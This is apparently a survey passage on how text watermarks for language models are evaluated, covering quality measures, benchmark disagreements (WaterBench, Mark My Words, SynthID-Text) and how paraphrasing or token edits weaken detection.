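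The likely reason is that *WaterJudge* varied the settings of one scheme. Strengthening a single watermark does more of the same kind of damage, so most measures get worse together. With DEW, too, raising λ from 2.0 to 2.5 worsened both perplexity and preference. Different schemes can do different kinds of damage, so a measure that works for tuning one scheme may not rank several schemes correctly.

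Some of the disagreement may also come from settings unrelated to the watermark. SynthID-Text and DiPmark are both distortion-free for single tokens, so their perplexities should be close, but they are 6.68 and 9.15. Schäfer and colleagues ran ATW with a penalty on repeated words, which makes text less predictable without necessarily making it worse. The positive score of k-SemStamp is also odd, since a watermark has no obvious way to improve a text. k-SemStamp generates whole sentences and keeps only those whose meaning falls in an allowed region, so its texts may end with a complete sentence, while the others stop at 200 tokens. The judge may have scored them higher for that.

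### Human ratings

Few watermark studies ask people to judge the text. *WaterBench* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for comparing watermarks, did so to check its main judge, GPT-4. Llama-2-7B-chat responded to instructions with no watermark and with each of four watermarks. GPT-4 compared each answer with one by text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, so a watermark that made answers worse would lower Llama's win rate.

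Tu and colleagues ran the human check at a watermarking strength of 0.7, where strength means the average TPR over all the tasks in the benchmark, not the size of the bias. Three annotators each voted on 100 answers from each of the five versions of the model. They preferred the unwatermarked model to text-davinci-003 in 50.3% of cases, while GPT-4 preferred it in 54.7%. GPT-4 preferred the watermarked versions in only 4% to 19% of cases, and the annotators' rates were similar.

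Tu and colleagues measured agreement on individual answers with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from just above 0.6 to 0.83 between GPT-4 and the annotators and was around 0.6 among the annotators, so GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. Kappa would have been about 0.1 if everyone had voted at random at each version's typical win rate, so they agreed not only because some versions were obviously bad.

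The check supports using GPT-4 as a judge when watermarks badly damage the text. The support is weaker when the damage is subtle, because nobody compared a watermarked answer directly with an unwatermarked one, and none of the watermarks tested was mild.

Dathathri and colleagues tested SynthID-Text by showing raters side-by-side answers to 3,000 ELI5 questions, one with the watermark and one without. Gemma 7B-IT, a small Google model, wrote both answers. The raters compared them on grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness and overall quality. None of the five showed a significant difference, whether the researchers included or excluded ties.

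They also ran a live experiment on Gemini, Google's chatbot, sending a random share of users' queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one. Across about 20 million responses, users' thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and their thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower, and neither difference was significant. (They describe both rates as shares of all the votes, but then the two differences should be equal and opposite, so the description may not be exact.) Google then turned the watermark on for Gemini.

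Both experiments used the distortion-free version of the tournament, with two competitors per match. Dathathri and colleagues measured the quality of the stronger versions by perplexity. Their evidence from human readers therefore covers only one setting, and their claim of a better trade-off than the red-green watermark depends on perplexity.

### How small a loss could these tests find?

"No significant difference" only rules out losses that the test was large enough to detect. The table lists, for each test, the estimated smallest true loss that would have given a significant result four times out of five. The estimates for Schäfer and colleagues and the SynthID-Text raters assume that half of the pairs were ties.

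| Test | Size | Result | Smallest loss likely to be found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and Zou, GPT-3.5 | 1,003 pairs | Net preference of −0.42 | 0.09 |
| Schäfer and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | 1,500 pairs per scheme | Net preference from −0.26 to +0.09 | 0.05 |
| Tu and colleagues, three annotators | 100 answers per version | Win rates close to GPT-4's | 20 points of win rate |
| Dathathri and colleagues, raters | 3,000 pairs | No significant difference | 0.04 |

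A net preference of 0.04 means, for example, that raters prefer the unwatermarked answer in 27% of pairs and the watermarked one in 23%. The SynthID-Text raters would almost certainly have noticed a loss as large as the 0.113 measured for the red-green watermark with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but they could easily have missed a loss of 0.02.

The human evaluation in *WaterBench* was too small to confirm anything but a very large loss in quality. Three people voted on the same 100 answers, which gives much less information than one vote on each of 300 answers, because an unusually good or bad answer affects all three votes. The human win rate was 50.3%, with a 95% interval of about 10 points either way, so chance could explain the gap between it and the 54.7% win rate from GPT-4's judgments.

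The smallest change the Gemini experiment could detect in the thumbs-up rate depends on the number of votes, because responses without votes don't count toward that rate. If one response in a hundred got a vote and 80% of the votes were thumbs-up, the test could detect a change of about 0.5 percentage points. If only one response in a thousand got a vote, with the same share of thumbs-up, the smallest detectable change would be about 1.6 points.

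A thumbs-up rate can miss small losses in quality, however precisely it is measured. Users see one answer and have nothing to compare it with, so they may not click anything if it is slightly vaguer than it would have been. They are more likely to react to errors, refusals and nonsense. The live test is therefore good evidence that the watermark rarely ruins an answer. The side-by-side test is better suited to finding a slight decline, but it covered only one small model and one kind of question.

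### Task scores

Problems with known answers can be scored without a human or model judge. Dathathri and colleagues report that SynthID-Text did not significantly change scores on standard benchmarks. *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2026) plots full trade-off curves between detectability and text quality, using task scores to measure quality.

Gloaguen and colleagues study multibit watermarks, which mark the text and also hide a message in it, such as a user's ID. They mainly use message accuracy instead of the true positive rate. Message accuracy is the share of watermarked texts from which the decoder recovers every bit of the message. Earlier schemes usually let each token carry one bit. In the new scheme, each candidate token gets a green or red label for every bit of the message, and the watermark favours tokens whose labels match as many of the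 bits as possible. A further version, Ours+, tracks the text so far and gives more weight to the bits that the decoder would still get wrong.

They tested Llama 3.1-8B on GSM8K, HumanEval and MBPP, the mathematics and programming sets from their earlier study, and on MATH500, a set of harder mathematics problems. One of their comparisons uses a 32-bit message and sets a minimum score for each benchmark. The last column below gives the estimated smallest loss that two single runs could reveal, given the number of problems in each set.

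| Benchmark | Score without watermark | Minimum score allowed | Largest loss allowed | Smallest loss likely to be found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.8% | 60% | 8.8 points | 5 points |
| HumanEval | 46.3% | 40% | 6.3 points | 15 points |
| MBPP | 53.0% | 45% | 8.0 points | 9 points |
| MATH500 | 29.8% | 25% | 4.8 points | 8 points |

Within these limits, Ours+ recovered the full message from 17.3% of texts, and the best competitor, RSBH, from 6.0%. The result was the same on all four benchmarks. That makes it more convincing than any one of them, because for three of the four the allowed loss is smaller than the test could reliably find. HumanEval is the least precise, with only 164 problems. (The estimates treat the two runs as independent. Comparing them problem by problem would make the tests somewhat more sensitive.)

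The ranking of the schemes changes in other settings. If the provider accepts lower scores on HumanEval and GSM8K, RSBH can recover more messages than Ours+ because RSBH adds an error-correcting code. Cycle-Shift is the best scheme for 16-bit messages but can't handle 32-bit ones. Cycle-Shift also ranks first by perplexity at 16 bits, and Ours+ ranks first at 32, so perplexity and task scores largely agree here.

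The quality scores come from code and mathematics, but the detection results come from ELI5 answers, as in the earlier study by the same group. The curves therefore don't show whether anyone could read the message in the code.

Task scores are objective but narrow. A clumsy program and an elegant one both pass if they give the right output. A watermark could make a model's prose vague or repetitive without changing its GSM8K score. But a single wrong token can break a program, so these tests can reveal damage that a reader would forgive in prose.

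### Different results for the same scheme

The evidence conflicts most on the exponential watermark. Singh and Zou found that GPT-3.5 preferred unwatermarked text to EXP-Edit text in 67.5% of pairs and preferred the EXP-Edit text in 25.3%, almost the same as their result for the red-green watermark at δ = 4. On scientific abstracts, it preferred the unwatermarked text 84% of the time.

Other tests show no such loss. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, EXP-Edit's average perplexity over 1,000 prompts was slightly lower than the unwatermarked model's. Gloaguen and colleagues tested Cycle-Shift, a scheme built on the exponential watermark. In its distortion-free form, its benchmark scores differed from the unwatermarked ones only by sampling noise.

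The judge's scores may reflect qualities that perplexity and mathematics problems don't measure, such as whether a long text stays coherent. In Singh and Zou's configuration, EXP-Edit also starts to reuse its random numbers after 256 tokens, so its guarantee doesn't cover longer texts.

But the comparison may also have been unequal. In the printed example, EXP-Edit continues the advertisement for land in North Carolina for a few sentences, then turns into a profile of Scott Morrison, the former Australian prime minister. A small model without instruction training can easily drift like this at a temperature of 1, with or without a watermark. Singh and Zou don't state the temperature for either set of texts. If they sampled the unwatermarked texts at a lower temperature, the judge would have penalised EXP-Edit for that difference. A second set of unwatermarked texts, sampled with the same settings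 as EXP-Edit, would have settled the question. Until someone repeats the experiment with one, the result is weak evidence against distortion-free watermarks.

Much of the apparent conflict over the red-green watermark comes from comparing different watermark strengths. The judges' net preference was −0.42 at δ = 4 and −0.113 at δ = 2. The models, judges and green shares also differed, but Singh and Zou saw the same trend within their own experiment. The kind of text also matters. Piet and colleagues found that settings that did little harm to prose noticeably damaged code, so an essay judge and a programming test can accurately measure different losses for the same watermark.

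The evidence agrees best on SynthID-Text. Human ratings, Gemini user feedback and standard benchmarks showed no significant loss of quality, and in an independent group's test, GPT-4o-mini gave it a net preference score of −0.002. That score varied by about ±0.06 across three runs, so a small loss is still possible. All of these tests assessed answers one at a time, so they would have missed the loss of variety between answers to the same prompt that Dathathri and colleagues themselves report.

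## What changes when schemes are matched on detection or on quality?

Two 2023 benchmarks tested red-green watermarks on Llama-2-7B-chat and got opposite results. In *WaterBench*, Tu and colleagues found that strong versions of the watermark lowered the model's overall score by more than 60%. In *Mark My Words* (revised in 2024), Piet and colleagues found almost no loss of quality in prose, and their detector needed only about 60 tokens to find the watermark.

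Tu and colleagues tuned the schemes to be equally detectable and then compared text quality, while Piet and colleagues capped the loss of quality and compared detection. Most of the disagreement between their results comes from the texts they chose and how strong they had to make the watermark.

### Equal detection

Tu and colleagues compared four versions of the red-green watermark. The hard version bans red tokens, and the soft version is the usual one with a bias δ. A third version uses the same green list at every position. The fourth, V2, comes from *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* and changes the hashing and how the z-score is calculated.

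They chose a target TPR of 0.95 or 0.7, which they call the "watermarking strength", and searched over γ and δ until each version came close to it. They then adjusted the detection threshold to get closer, fixed the settings and measured quality on nine tasks. For eight of these, the score is mostly the overlap with a reference answer. The ninth consists of open-ended instructions, and its score is the model's win rate against text-davinci-003, as judged by GPT-4. The overall score is the average of the nine.

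| Version | Score at TPR 0.95 | Loss | Score at TPR 0.7 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 28.3 | – | 28.3 | – |
| Hard | 10.1 | 64% | 18.4 | 35% |
| Soft | 10.7 | 62% | 18.6 | 34% |
| Fixed list | 9.1 | 68% | 14.5 | 49% |
| V2 | 11.2 | 60% | 19.5 | 31% |

The target TPR affects text quality scores more than the choice of version does. The worst score at a TPR of 0.7 is 14.5, and the best at 0.95 is 11.2. A researcher who tuned the fixed-list version to 0.7 and V2 to 0.95 would therefore report that the fixed-list version produces better text, even though V2 scores higher at either target when both are tuned to it.

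The damage was greatest on open-ended instructions. At 0.95, the win rate fell from 54.7% to 1.1% or less, a relative loss of at least 98%. The unwatermarked model was about as good as its rival, so an answer only needed to become clearly worse than the rival's to lose, and the fall in win rate overstates how much value the answers lost.

Still, some answers really were ruined. In one printed example, the model repeats "Ghana supplies" over and over. Such a loop can sustain itself because each repetition brings back the same green lists. It usually runs to the length limit. Tu and colleagues suspect that the watermark makes the end token less likely, as it did in *WaterJudge*.

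The settings behind these results are extreme. For the three versions that have a δ, the search ended at values between 10 and 15, while Kirchenbauer and colleagues had used 2 in their main example. A δ of 10 multiplies the odds of a green token by about 22,000. If green tokens have only 2% of the probability, it raises their share to 99.8%. At a target of 0.95, the green list held only 10% or 25% of the vocabulary. To reach the lower target of 0.7, Tu and colleagues enlarged the green list to between 65% and 75% and kept δ at 12.5 or more. In effect, all four versions, including the soft one, banned red tokens almost completely, so we can learn little from these results about the mild biases that a provider would be more likely to use.

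### Equal quality

Piet and colleagues instead matched schemes on quality. They searched more than 1,200 configurations of four schemes for those that lowered quality by at most 1%, as rated by a language model, and compared their watermark sizes at an FPR of 2%. For the red-green watermark, they chose γ = 0.5 with δ between 2.5 and 5, which gave a size of about 60 tokens. Their benchmark also scores resistance to tampering.

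An FPR of 2% is lenient, because it means accusing one innocent writer in fifty. Its threshold is z = 2.05, while Tu and colleagues used thresholds of around 4. The required length grows with the square of z, so a watermark that takes 60 tokens to detect at 2% would take about 230 at z = 4, which is practical for an essay but not for a short reply. The same formula implies that about 63% of the tokens were green. In the early experiment with OPT-1.3B, the share was 80% at a δ of only 2, so the watermark seems to have much less influence on a chat model's choice of tokens.

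The schemes' ranking depended on temperature. At a temperature of 1, the exponential watermark was slightly ahead of the red-green one. Lowering the temperature weakens the exponential watermark by reducing entropy. For example, if two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature 1, the watermark raises the average detection score by 0.38 per token. At 0.7 it raises the score by 0.29, so the text must be about 1.7 times as long to be detected as reliably. At zero, the model always outputs the more likely token, so there is no signal.

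A red-green watermark can still work at temperature zero if the software adds δ to the logits before it applies the temperature. The two tokens' logits are 1.39 apart, so with δ = 2 the software picks whichever token is green. A provider that runs its model at low temperature therefore has a reason to prefer the red-green scheme, and this reason wouldn't show up in a test at temperature 1.

A cap of 1% is hard to enforce with the 296 texts per configuration that Piet and colleagues had. Suppose that individual ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points out of 100. The difference between two average ratings then has a standard error of 1.2 points, which is more than the cap. A configuration that truly lowers quality by 2 points would pass about one time in five. (Using the same prompts for both sets of texts reduces the noise somewhat.) Among hundreds of configurations, some would pass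 by chance, and picking the smallest watermark among those that pass favours strong settings whose measured loss was too low. The chosen configuration's true loss is therefore probably a little above 1%, though hardly by enough to overturn the general verdict on prose.

Watermarking again reduced the quality of code more than that of prose. *Mark My Words* reports that watermarking Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a newer model than the one used for prose, lowered the share of programs that passed their tests from 17.5% to about 11%, a drop of more than a third. Two schemes that each lower essay quality by 1% could differ widely in how many programs they break, so matching them on prose quality doesn't match them on code quality.

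### The dispute over short answers

In *Mark My Words*, Piet and colleagues object that *WaterBench* forces the schemes to be detectable in very short answers. Four of *WaterBench*'s nine tasks have reference answers that average fewer than ten tokens. These include two sets of factual questions, one averaging about three tokens and the other fewer than two, and a task that involves completing a single line of code, which averages nine.

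Tu and colleagues chose these tasks to make detection difficult. They varied the length of the answers because a shorter answer can hold less of a watermark's signal. Earlier studies mostly had a model continue long news articles, which is about the easiest case for detection.

An answer of T tokens has its highest z-score, √(T(1 − γ)/γ), when every token is green, so it can pass a threshold of 4 only if T is at least 16γ/(1 − γ).

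| Green share γ | Shortest answer that can reach z = 4 |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 48 tokens |
| 0.50 | 16 tokens |
| 0.25 | 6 tokens |
| 0.10 | 2 tokens |

With γ = 0.5, no answer of fewer than 16 tokens can pass the detection test, however large δ is. Marking such answers requires a smaller green list, so the search shrank it. But the provider in this experiment uses one setting for all text, so the model also had to write essays and summaries with a tenth or a quarter of the vocabulary.

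The extra strength barely improved detection on long texts but made their quality much worse. When users ask for long explanations, the soft watermark tuned to an average TPR of 0.7 already had a TPR of 100%, with a 9% loss in overlap with the reference answer. Tuning it to 0.95 left the TPR at 100% but raised the loss to 53%. For V2, the same change raised the TPR from 99.5% to 100% and the loss from 9% to 37%. The objection is therefore fair about quality, since most of the damage to long answers at the higher target came from the extra strength needed to detect the watermark in short ones.

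The z-test is also unreliable for such short answers. With γ = 0.1, an unmarked answer of two tokens has a 1% chance of being entirely green, which gives a z of 4.2. Under the normal approximation, the chance of a z that high is only about one in 90,000.

Tu and colleagues measured false positive rates of 0.7% and 2.0% for the soft watermark on the two sets of factual questions, far higher than a threshold of 4 should allow.

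The lesson for a provider depends on whether it needs to mark short answers. A teacher has little reason to test a three-word reply, so a watermark loses little value by leaving such replies unmarked. But the short tasks show that a TPR measured on 200-token texts can't be used to predict detection on 20-token replies.

### Differences that the short answers don't explain

Even at the lower target, GPT-4's preference for the model's answers to open-ended instructions fell by 65% to 69% in three of the four versions, and by 93% with the fixed list. These answers were long enough for detection, with TPRs between 93% and 97%, so something other than length must explain why *Mark My Words* reported a loss of 1% or less.

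The settings account for part of it. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 98% and spreads the other 2% over many tokens. The table shows how often the model writes a different token under each setting, averaged over keys.

| Setting | Used by | Other token chosen |
|---|---|---|
| No watermark | – | 2% |
| γ = 0.5, δ = 2.5 | Piet and colleagues | 6% |
| γ = 0.5, δ = 5 | Piet and colleagues | 31% |
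| γ = 0.75, δ = 15 | Tu and colleagues, TPR 0.7 | 26% |
| γ = 0.25, δ = 15 | Tu and colleagues, TPR 0.95 | 75% |
| γ = 0.1, δ = 10 | Tu and colleagues, TPR 0.95 | 88% |

The contrast is very large at the higher target. At the lower target, the two groups' settings overlap, at least at this kind of position, so the remaining gap probably comes from how they measured quality. Piet and colleagues had a model rate the texts, while Tu and colleagues had GPT-4 choose between two answers. Ratings are coarse, so two answers can both earn four out of five even though a judge who sees them together would nearly always pick the same one. Singh and Zou's experiment fits this explanation, because their judge preferred the unwatermarked text in two thirds of pairs at δ = 4, which is within the range that Piet and colleagues settled on.

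A cap of 1% on an average rating doesn't guarantee that readers would find the texts equally good. Nobody seems to have run both measures on the same texts, which would take little work and show how much of the gap comes from the choice of measure.

### What an equal average leaves unequal

Schemes with the same average TPR can differ on each kind of text. These are the rates behind the target of 0.7 in Tu and colleagues' experiment:

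| Kind of task | Soft | Fixed list | V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| Reasoning and code, short answers | 41% | 25% | 40% |
| Summaries | 92% | 96% | 89% |
| Open-ended instructions | 95% | 93% | 94% |
| Long explanations | 100% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| All texts | 71% | 70% | 69% |

The 70% average TPR comes from catching nearly all the long texts and missing most of the short ones, and no single kind of task has a TPR close to it. The fixed-list version did slightly better on factual questions because its green list was smaller, so an answer could be detected with 30 green tokens, while the soft version needed 53.

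The two averages also use different weights. The published figures imply that the overall TPR is an average over texts and the overall quality score is an average over tasks. The 805 open-ended instructions make up a third of the texts but one of the nine tasks, so they count three times as much for detection as for quality.

The fixed list ranks last overall at both targets, but it is the best of the four on factual questions at the 0.95 target. On those questions, it has the highest quality (13.6, against 11.2 for V2), the highest TPR (96%, against 84%) and no false positives. On long explanations, it has the lowest quality, at 5.2 against 9.9 or more for the others. A provider whose users mostly ask for facts would therefore choose a different scheme than a provider whose users mostly want explanations.

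V2's first place is also less secure than the overall scores suggest. At 0.95, it leads the hard version by 1.1 points, but all of that lead comes from the factual questions. V2 has better quality on those questions but catches 84% of answers, compared with 90% for the hard version, so its watermark may have been weaker there. On the other three groups of reference-scored tasks combined, the hard version is slightly ahead.

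The ranking changed again when Tu and colleagues repeated the test with the larger Llama-2-13B-chat. The hard version outperformed V2 on both score (11.6 against 11.1) and TPR (97.8% against 93.8%), and produced no more false positives than V2. On InternLM-7B, a model from another developer, V2 led by a wide margin, scoring 8.9 against 6.6 for the runner-up.

### Unequal false alarms

Schemes matched on TPR can still differ in FPR. At the target TPR of 0.95, V2 flagged 0.1% of unwatermarked texts and the fixed list flagged 3.1%. On long explanations, the fixed list flagged 30 of 400 reference answers (7.5%), while the normal approximation predicts about one in 75,000 at its threshold. With a fixed list, a few very common words that happen to be green can make ordinary English look watermarked in every text. Lists that change from token to token reduce this effect because the same common word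 is green in some places and not in others.

Lowering the fixed list's FPR to match V2's would require a higher threshold, which would also lower its TPR. Bringing the TPR back to 0.95 would then require a stronger watermark, which would reduce text quality further. The fixed list already ranked last, so this correction would widen the gap without changing the order. The same kind of correction could reverse the order of schemes that are close together.

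The last step of the tuning makes this problem worse, because Tu and colleagues adjusted each version's threshold to bring its TPR closer to the target, which also changes the FPR. For the 0.7 target, they used a threshold of 3.8 for V2 and 4.2 for the hard and soft versions. In theory, these correspond to one false alarm in 14,000 texts and one in 75,000. The lower threshold lets V2 reach the target with a slightly weaker watermark, though the effect on quality is probably small. The benchmark's 2,405 texts are too few to test whether the FPRs differ as the theory predicts.

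It would be safer to fix the FPR first, then set each threshold on a large sample of unwatermarked text, and only then tune γ and δ to reach the target TPR.

### Several settings with the same detection rate

Different settings can reach the same target TPR. A small green list with a moderate δ can give the same rate as a larger list with a larger δ, and the two can harm the text differently. Tu and colleagues report two such settings for the soft watermark.

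| Measure | γ = 0.1, δ = 10 | γ = 0.25, δ = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 94.9% | 96.7% |
| FPR | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Overall quality | 10.7 | 11.0 |
| Quality on factual questions | 7.7 | 4.7 |
| Quality on long explanations | 9.9 | 13.0 |

They used the first setting in their main results because its TPR is closer to 0.95, but the second has a higher TPR and a higher overall score at the same FPR. With the second setting, the soft watermark would trail V2 by 0.2 points instead of 0.5, and it would detect 96.7% of watermarked texts, compared with 94.1% for V2. Which scheme ranks higher would then depend on whether one cares more about detection or quality.

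The differences on single tasks are larger, about three points in opposite directions. The choice between two settings of one scheme can therefore matter more than the choice between schemes, which is a problem for a benchmark that tests each scheme at one setting. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that a full Pareto frontier, with quality plotted against the TPR at a fixed FPR, would be more accurate. They decided against it because of the computation required and because they wanted new schemes to be easy for others to add.

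Some schemes can't be matched this way. Tu and colleagues also tried a distortion-free watermark based on Gumbel scores, with a threshold meant to keep the FPR below 0.05%. Its quality was high, but its TPR was too low. A scheme without a strength setting can't be adjusted to reach a TPR of 0.95, so its score isn't comparable with those of schemes that were. A cap on quality suits it better, because it can be compared with other schemes under the cap. This is one reason the two ways of matching can favour different schemes.

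### One setting for different levels of entropy

A provider usually has to choose a setting before it knows what users will ask for. Qin, Tu and colleagues (2026) designed the *EntroBench* benchmark around this situation. They tuned eight watermarking schemes on a single dataset, which they call the anchor, and compared them on seven tasks at three levels of entropy.

Tuning on an anchor makes the schemes equal on the anchor only. Take a one-layer tournament with two competitors and a red-green watermark with γ = 0.5 and δ = 1.1. Where two tokens are equally likely, both schemes choose a high-scoring or green token 75% of the time, and both need 64 tokens to reach z = 4. If the anchor consisted of such positions, the match would be perfect. Now move both schemes to text in which every position offers one token at 98% and another at 2%:

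| Text | Red-green, tokens needed | Tournament, tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| Two equally likely tokens | 64 | 64 |
| One token at 98%, one at 2% | about 6,200 | about 10,400 |

The tournament now needs about 70% more text than the red-green watermark, but it does less harm. It leaves the average chance of the unlikely token at 2%, while the red-green watermark raises it to 3.2%. Neither scheme is better on both detection and quality for the second kind of text, although they had equal detection on the first.

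Qin and colleagues found that current schemes struggle to perform consistently across the three levels, and that the trade-off between detectability and quality varies with both task and entropy. (Ordinary edits by users weakened the signal further.) This confirms on a wider set of schemes what the code tests had suggested. It doesn't show that the ranking changes from level to level, because all eight schemes could get worse in low-entropy text and still keep their order. The fixed list in *WaterBench* is better evidence for reversals, since it came first on factual questions and last on long explanations. However, the factual answers were also much shorter, so the reversal could be due to length as well as entropy.

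Designers have tried to deal with low entropy by watermarking only the uncertain tokens. This protects code and set phrases, but the detector then has to identify which tokens were uncertain. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Invisible Entropy* that earlier schemes of this kind recompute the entropy with the original model. That makes detection slow and computationally demanding, and anyone who runs the detector needs access to the model, which the provider may not want to give. Gu and colleagues instead train a small classifier to predict from the text whether the next token's entropy is high or low, and they set the boundary between the two adaptively.

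A comparison matched on TPR or on quality leaves out how much compute detection takes. A scheme whose detector runs a large language model over every text could match or beat one whose detector only counts green tokens, yet a platform that checks millions of posts a day might be unable to use the first scheme. Tu and colleagues measured generation speed and found little difference between their four versions. All four have detectors that need little compute, so leaving out detection compute hardly matters for them. It matters more for entropy-based schemes, whose better results on code may depend on a detector that takes about as much compute to run as the model itself.

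## How does the allowed attack change the ranking?

The comparisons so far mostly tested unedited model output. But users shorten, correct, translate and rewrite the output, and some do it to hide where the text came from. A watermark that ranks first on unedited text can rank lower after such changes. A claim about robustness therefore needs an attack budget, which specifies how much of the text the attacker may change, how capable their paraphrasing model is, how much quality loss they accept and whether they have access to the detector.

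Two robustness figures aren't comparable if the attacks had different budgets, even if they carry the same label. Two benchmarks use the label "CP-3-10" for pasting three pieces of watermarked text into a human document. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer and colleagues), the three pieces together make up 10% of the document. In *Watermark under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), each piece makes up 10%, so three times as much of the document is watermarked. "Translation" is just as ambiguous, because some researchers translate a text into another language and back before testing it, while others test the foreign text itself.

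### What edits do to the signal

The earlier text has 200 tokens, of which 150 are green, giving z = 7.07 with γ = 0.5. Suppose someone without the key replaces a random 20% of the tokens. If the green list is the same at every position, the other 80% keep their colours and the replacements are green half the time, so the expected z falls to 0.8 × 7.07, or 5.7. If each token's colour depends on the token before it, a token keeps its watermark signal only if neither it nor the previous token is replaced. The probability of this is 0.8², or 0.64, so the expected z falls to 4.5.

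The table extends the calculation to an attack that replaces 40% of the tokens and to a scheme that hashes the four preceding tokens, as SynthID-Text does. The numbers in brackets are the tokens needed to reach z = 4.

| Tokens replaced | Fixed green list | Hash of one preceding token | Hash of four preceding tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1 (64) | 7.1 (64) | 7.1 (64) |
| 20% | 5.7 (100) | 4.5 (156) | 2.3 (596) |
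| 40% | 4.2 (178) | 2.5 (494) | 0.5 (about 10,600) |

At 20%, the fixed list and the one-token hash both pass the threshold of 4 on average. At 40%, only the fixed list does, and so narrowly that about four in ten of its texts would fall below the threshold by chance.

The required length grows with the inverse square of the surviving signal, so with 36% of the signal left, the text must be 1/0.36², or 7.7, times as long. *Catch-22* (Pratihar and Mukhopadhyay, 2026) derives a related law for schemes that change token probabilities, in which the KL divergence available for detection shrinks quadratically as edits increase. The fixed list fits this pattern, since replacing 40% of the tokens leaves about 0.6², or 36%, of the divergence.

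The calculation assumes that the replacements are scattered at random and that nobody inserts or deletes tokens. Scattered replacements weaken schemes that hash the context much more than replacements in a single block do. If the 80 replaced tokens formed one block, only one token outside it would lose its signal under the one-token hash, and z would be 4.2 instead of 2.5. Real edits probably fall between these two cases.

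The calculation also starts every scheme at the same z. Suppose instead that the fixed list uses a weaker bias and starts at 6. After 10% of the tokens change, the fixed list has a z of 5.4 and the one-token hash has 5.7. After 20%, the fixed list is ahead, with 4.8 to the hash's 4.5. The two scores are equal at about 15%, so two papers could rank the same schemes in opposite orders by choosing different edit rates.

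Some papers do state the edit rate. *Improved Unbiased Watermark for Large Language Models* tested MCmark on 1,000 texts with 5%, 10% and 20% of the tokens replaced, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and found it more robust than five other distortion-free schemes. Because all six are distortion-free, their text quality is roughly equal by that standard. But the comparison includes no red-green watermark, so it can't show whether MCmark is more robust than watermarks in general.

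### Longer texts

*On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* recommends measuring robustness by the amount of text a detector needs, because evidence of a watermark accumulates with length. In its main experiments, LLaMA-7B continued web pages with a red-green watermark (γ = 0.25, δ = 2). GPT-3.5 and Dipper, an 11-billion-parameter paraphrasing model, then rewrote the continuations.

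Without paraphrasing, the AUROC was above 0.999. Paraphrasing lowered it by 0.05 to 0.15 for texts of about 200 tokens, and by less than 0.1 for texts that started with 600. The longer texts stayed easier to detect even though paraphrasing with Dipper shortened them to about 500 tokens and with GPT-3.5 to about 300. Part of the drop comes from lost length, because halving a text's length lowers the z-score by 29% even if every remaining token keeps its colour.

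These AUROCs make the watermark look more robust than it would be in practice, because in the earlier idealised case an AUROC of 0.90 corresponds to a TPR of only about 30% at an FPR of 1%.

The researchers also asked 14 graduate students to rewrite watermarked answers to evade the detector while keeping the meaning and length. The most successful could win gift certificates. The students removed more of the signal than either model did, but on average the detector still found the watermark after about 800 tokens, at an FPR of one in 100,000. By the z formula, about 31.5% of those tokens were green, compared with 25% expected by chance. A detector could therefore catch a typical rewritten essay of that length, but probably not a single rewritten paragraph.

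Pasting watermarked passages into a human-written document can hide the watermark better than paraphrasing does. According to the results section, when a quarter of the document was watermarked, the AUROC was below 0.7 at 200 tokens and below 0.85 at 600. The introduction gives a figure above 0.95 for the same share at 600 tokens. The two 600-token figures may differ because they refer to different numbers of passages or to different detectors, one of which searches for the stretch of text with the highest z-score.

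The attack also changed how watermarking compared with searching a database of everything the model had written. The search did as well or better against paraphrases, but the watermark did better when the text was part of a longer document written by a human. The study tested only one family of watermarks, mostly at one setting, so unequal text quality was hardly a concern. For the same reason, the results can't rank different families.

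### Weighing removal against damage

An attacker gains little by removing a watermark if doing so ruins the text. Piet and colleagues account for this in *MARKMYWORDS* with a tamper-resistance score. For each attack, they measure the share of the text's quality that remains, as rated by a language model, and the share of texts in which the detector still finds the watermark. They plot each attack with remaining quality on the horizontal axis and detection rate on the vertical axis.

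Two more points need no measurement, because an untouched text keeps all its quality and its watermark, and an empty text keeps neither. Straight lines through the lowest points form the lower edge of the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the points. An attacker can reach any point on this edge, on average, by choosing at random between the attacks at the two ends of the line it lies on. The score is twice the area under the edge and runs from 0 (easily removed) to 1.

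If the only attack leaves a share q of the quality and a share w of the watermarks, the score is 1 − (q − w). For example, an attack that leaves 90% of the quality and 40% of the watermarks gives a score of 0.5. Adding a second attack that leaves 70% of the quality and 50% of the watermarks wouldn't change the score, because the first attack preserves more quality and removes more watermarks.

In their main ranking, Piet and colleagues required a score above 0.2. This is a low threshold, since a watermark could pass with 0.21 even if an attack that reduced quality by 5% removed 84% of the marks.

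The score also leaves out paraphrasing, though it includes translation into another language and back. Piet and colleagues argue that paraphrasing requires large or closed models, which can be expensive or hard to obtain and might carry watermarks of their own. Even a perfect score of 1 is therefore weak evidence of resistance to paraphrasing. In their data, it meant only that paraphrases by GPT-3.5 succeeded less than 70% of the time.

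The paper reports the effect of paraphrasing separately, for the best settings of the red-green and exponential watermarks. According to the introduction, GPT-3.5 removed 50% of the marks from the best scheme, but according to the results section, it succeeded at least 60% of the time. Translating the text into Russian and back removed less than 20% at all but one of the temperatures tested. These figures are for a false positive rate of 2%, and more marks would be lost at a stricter threshold.

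Piet and colleagues allowed each of these schemes a quality loss of at most 1%, so the schemes had nearly equal quality before the attack, which makes the comparison unusually fair. But they chose the settings mainly to make the watermark detectable in short texts, so other settings within the same limit might survive paraphrasing better. They also found that hashing more preceding tokens reduced tamper resistance, as expected from the calculation above.

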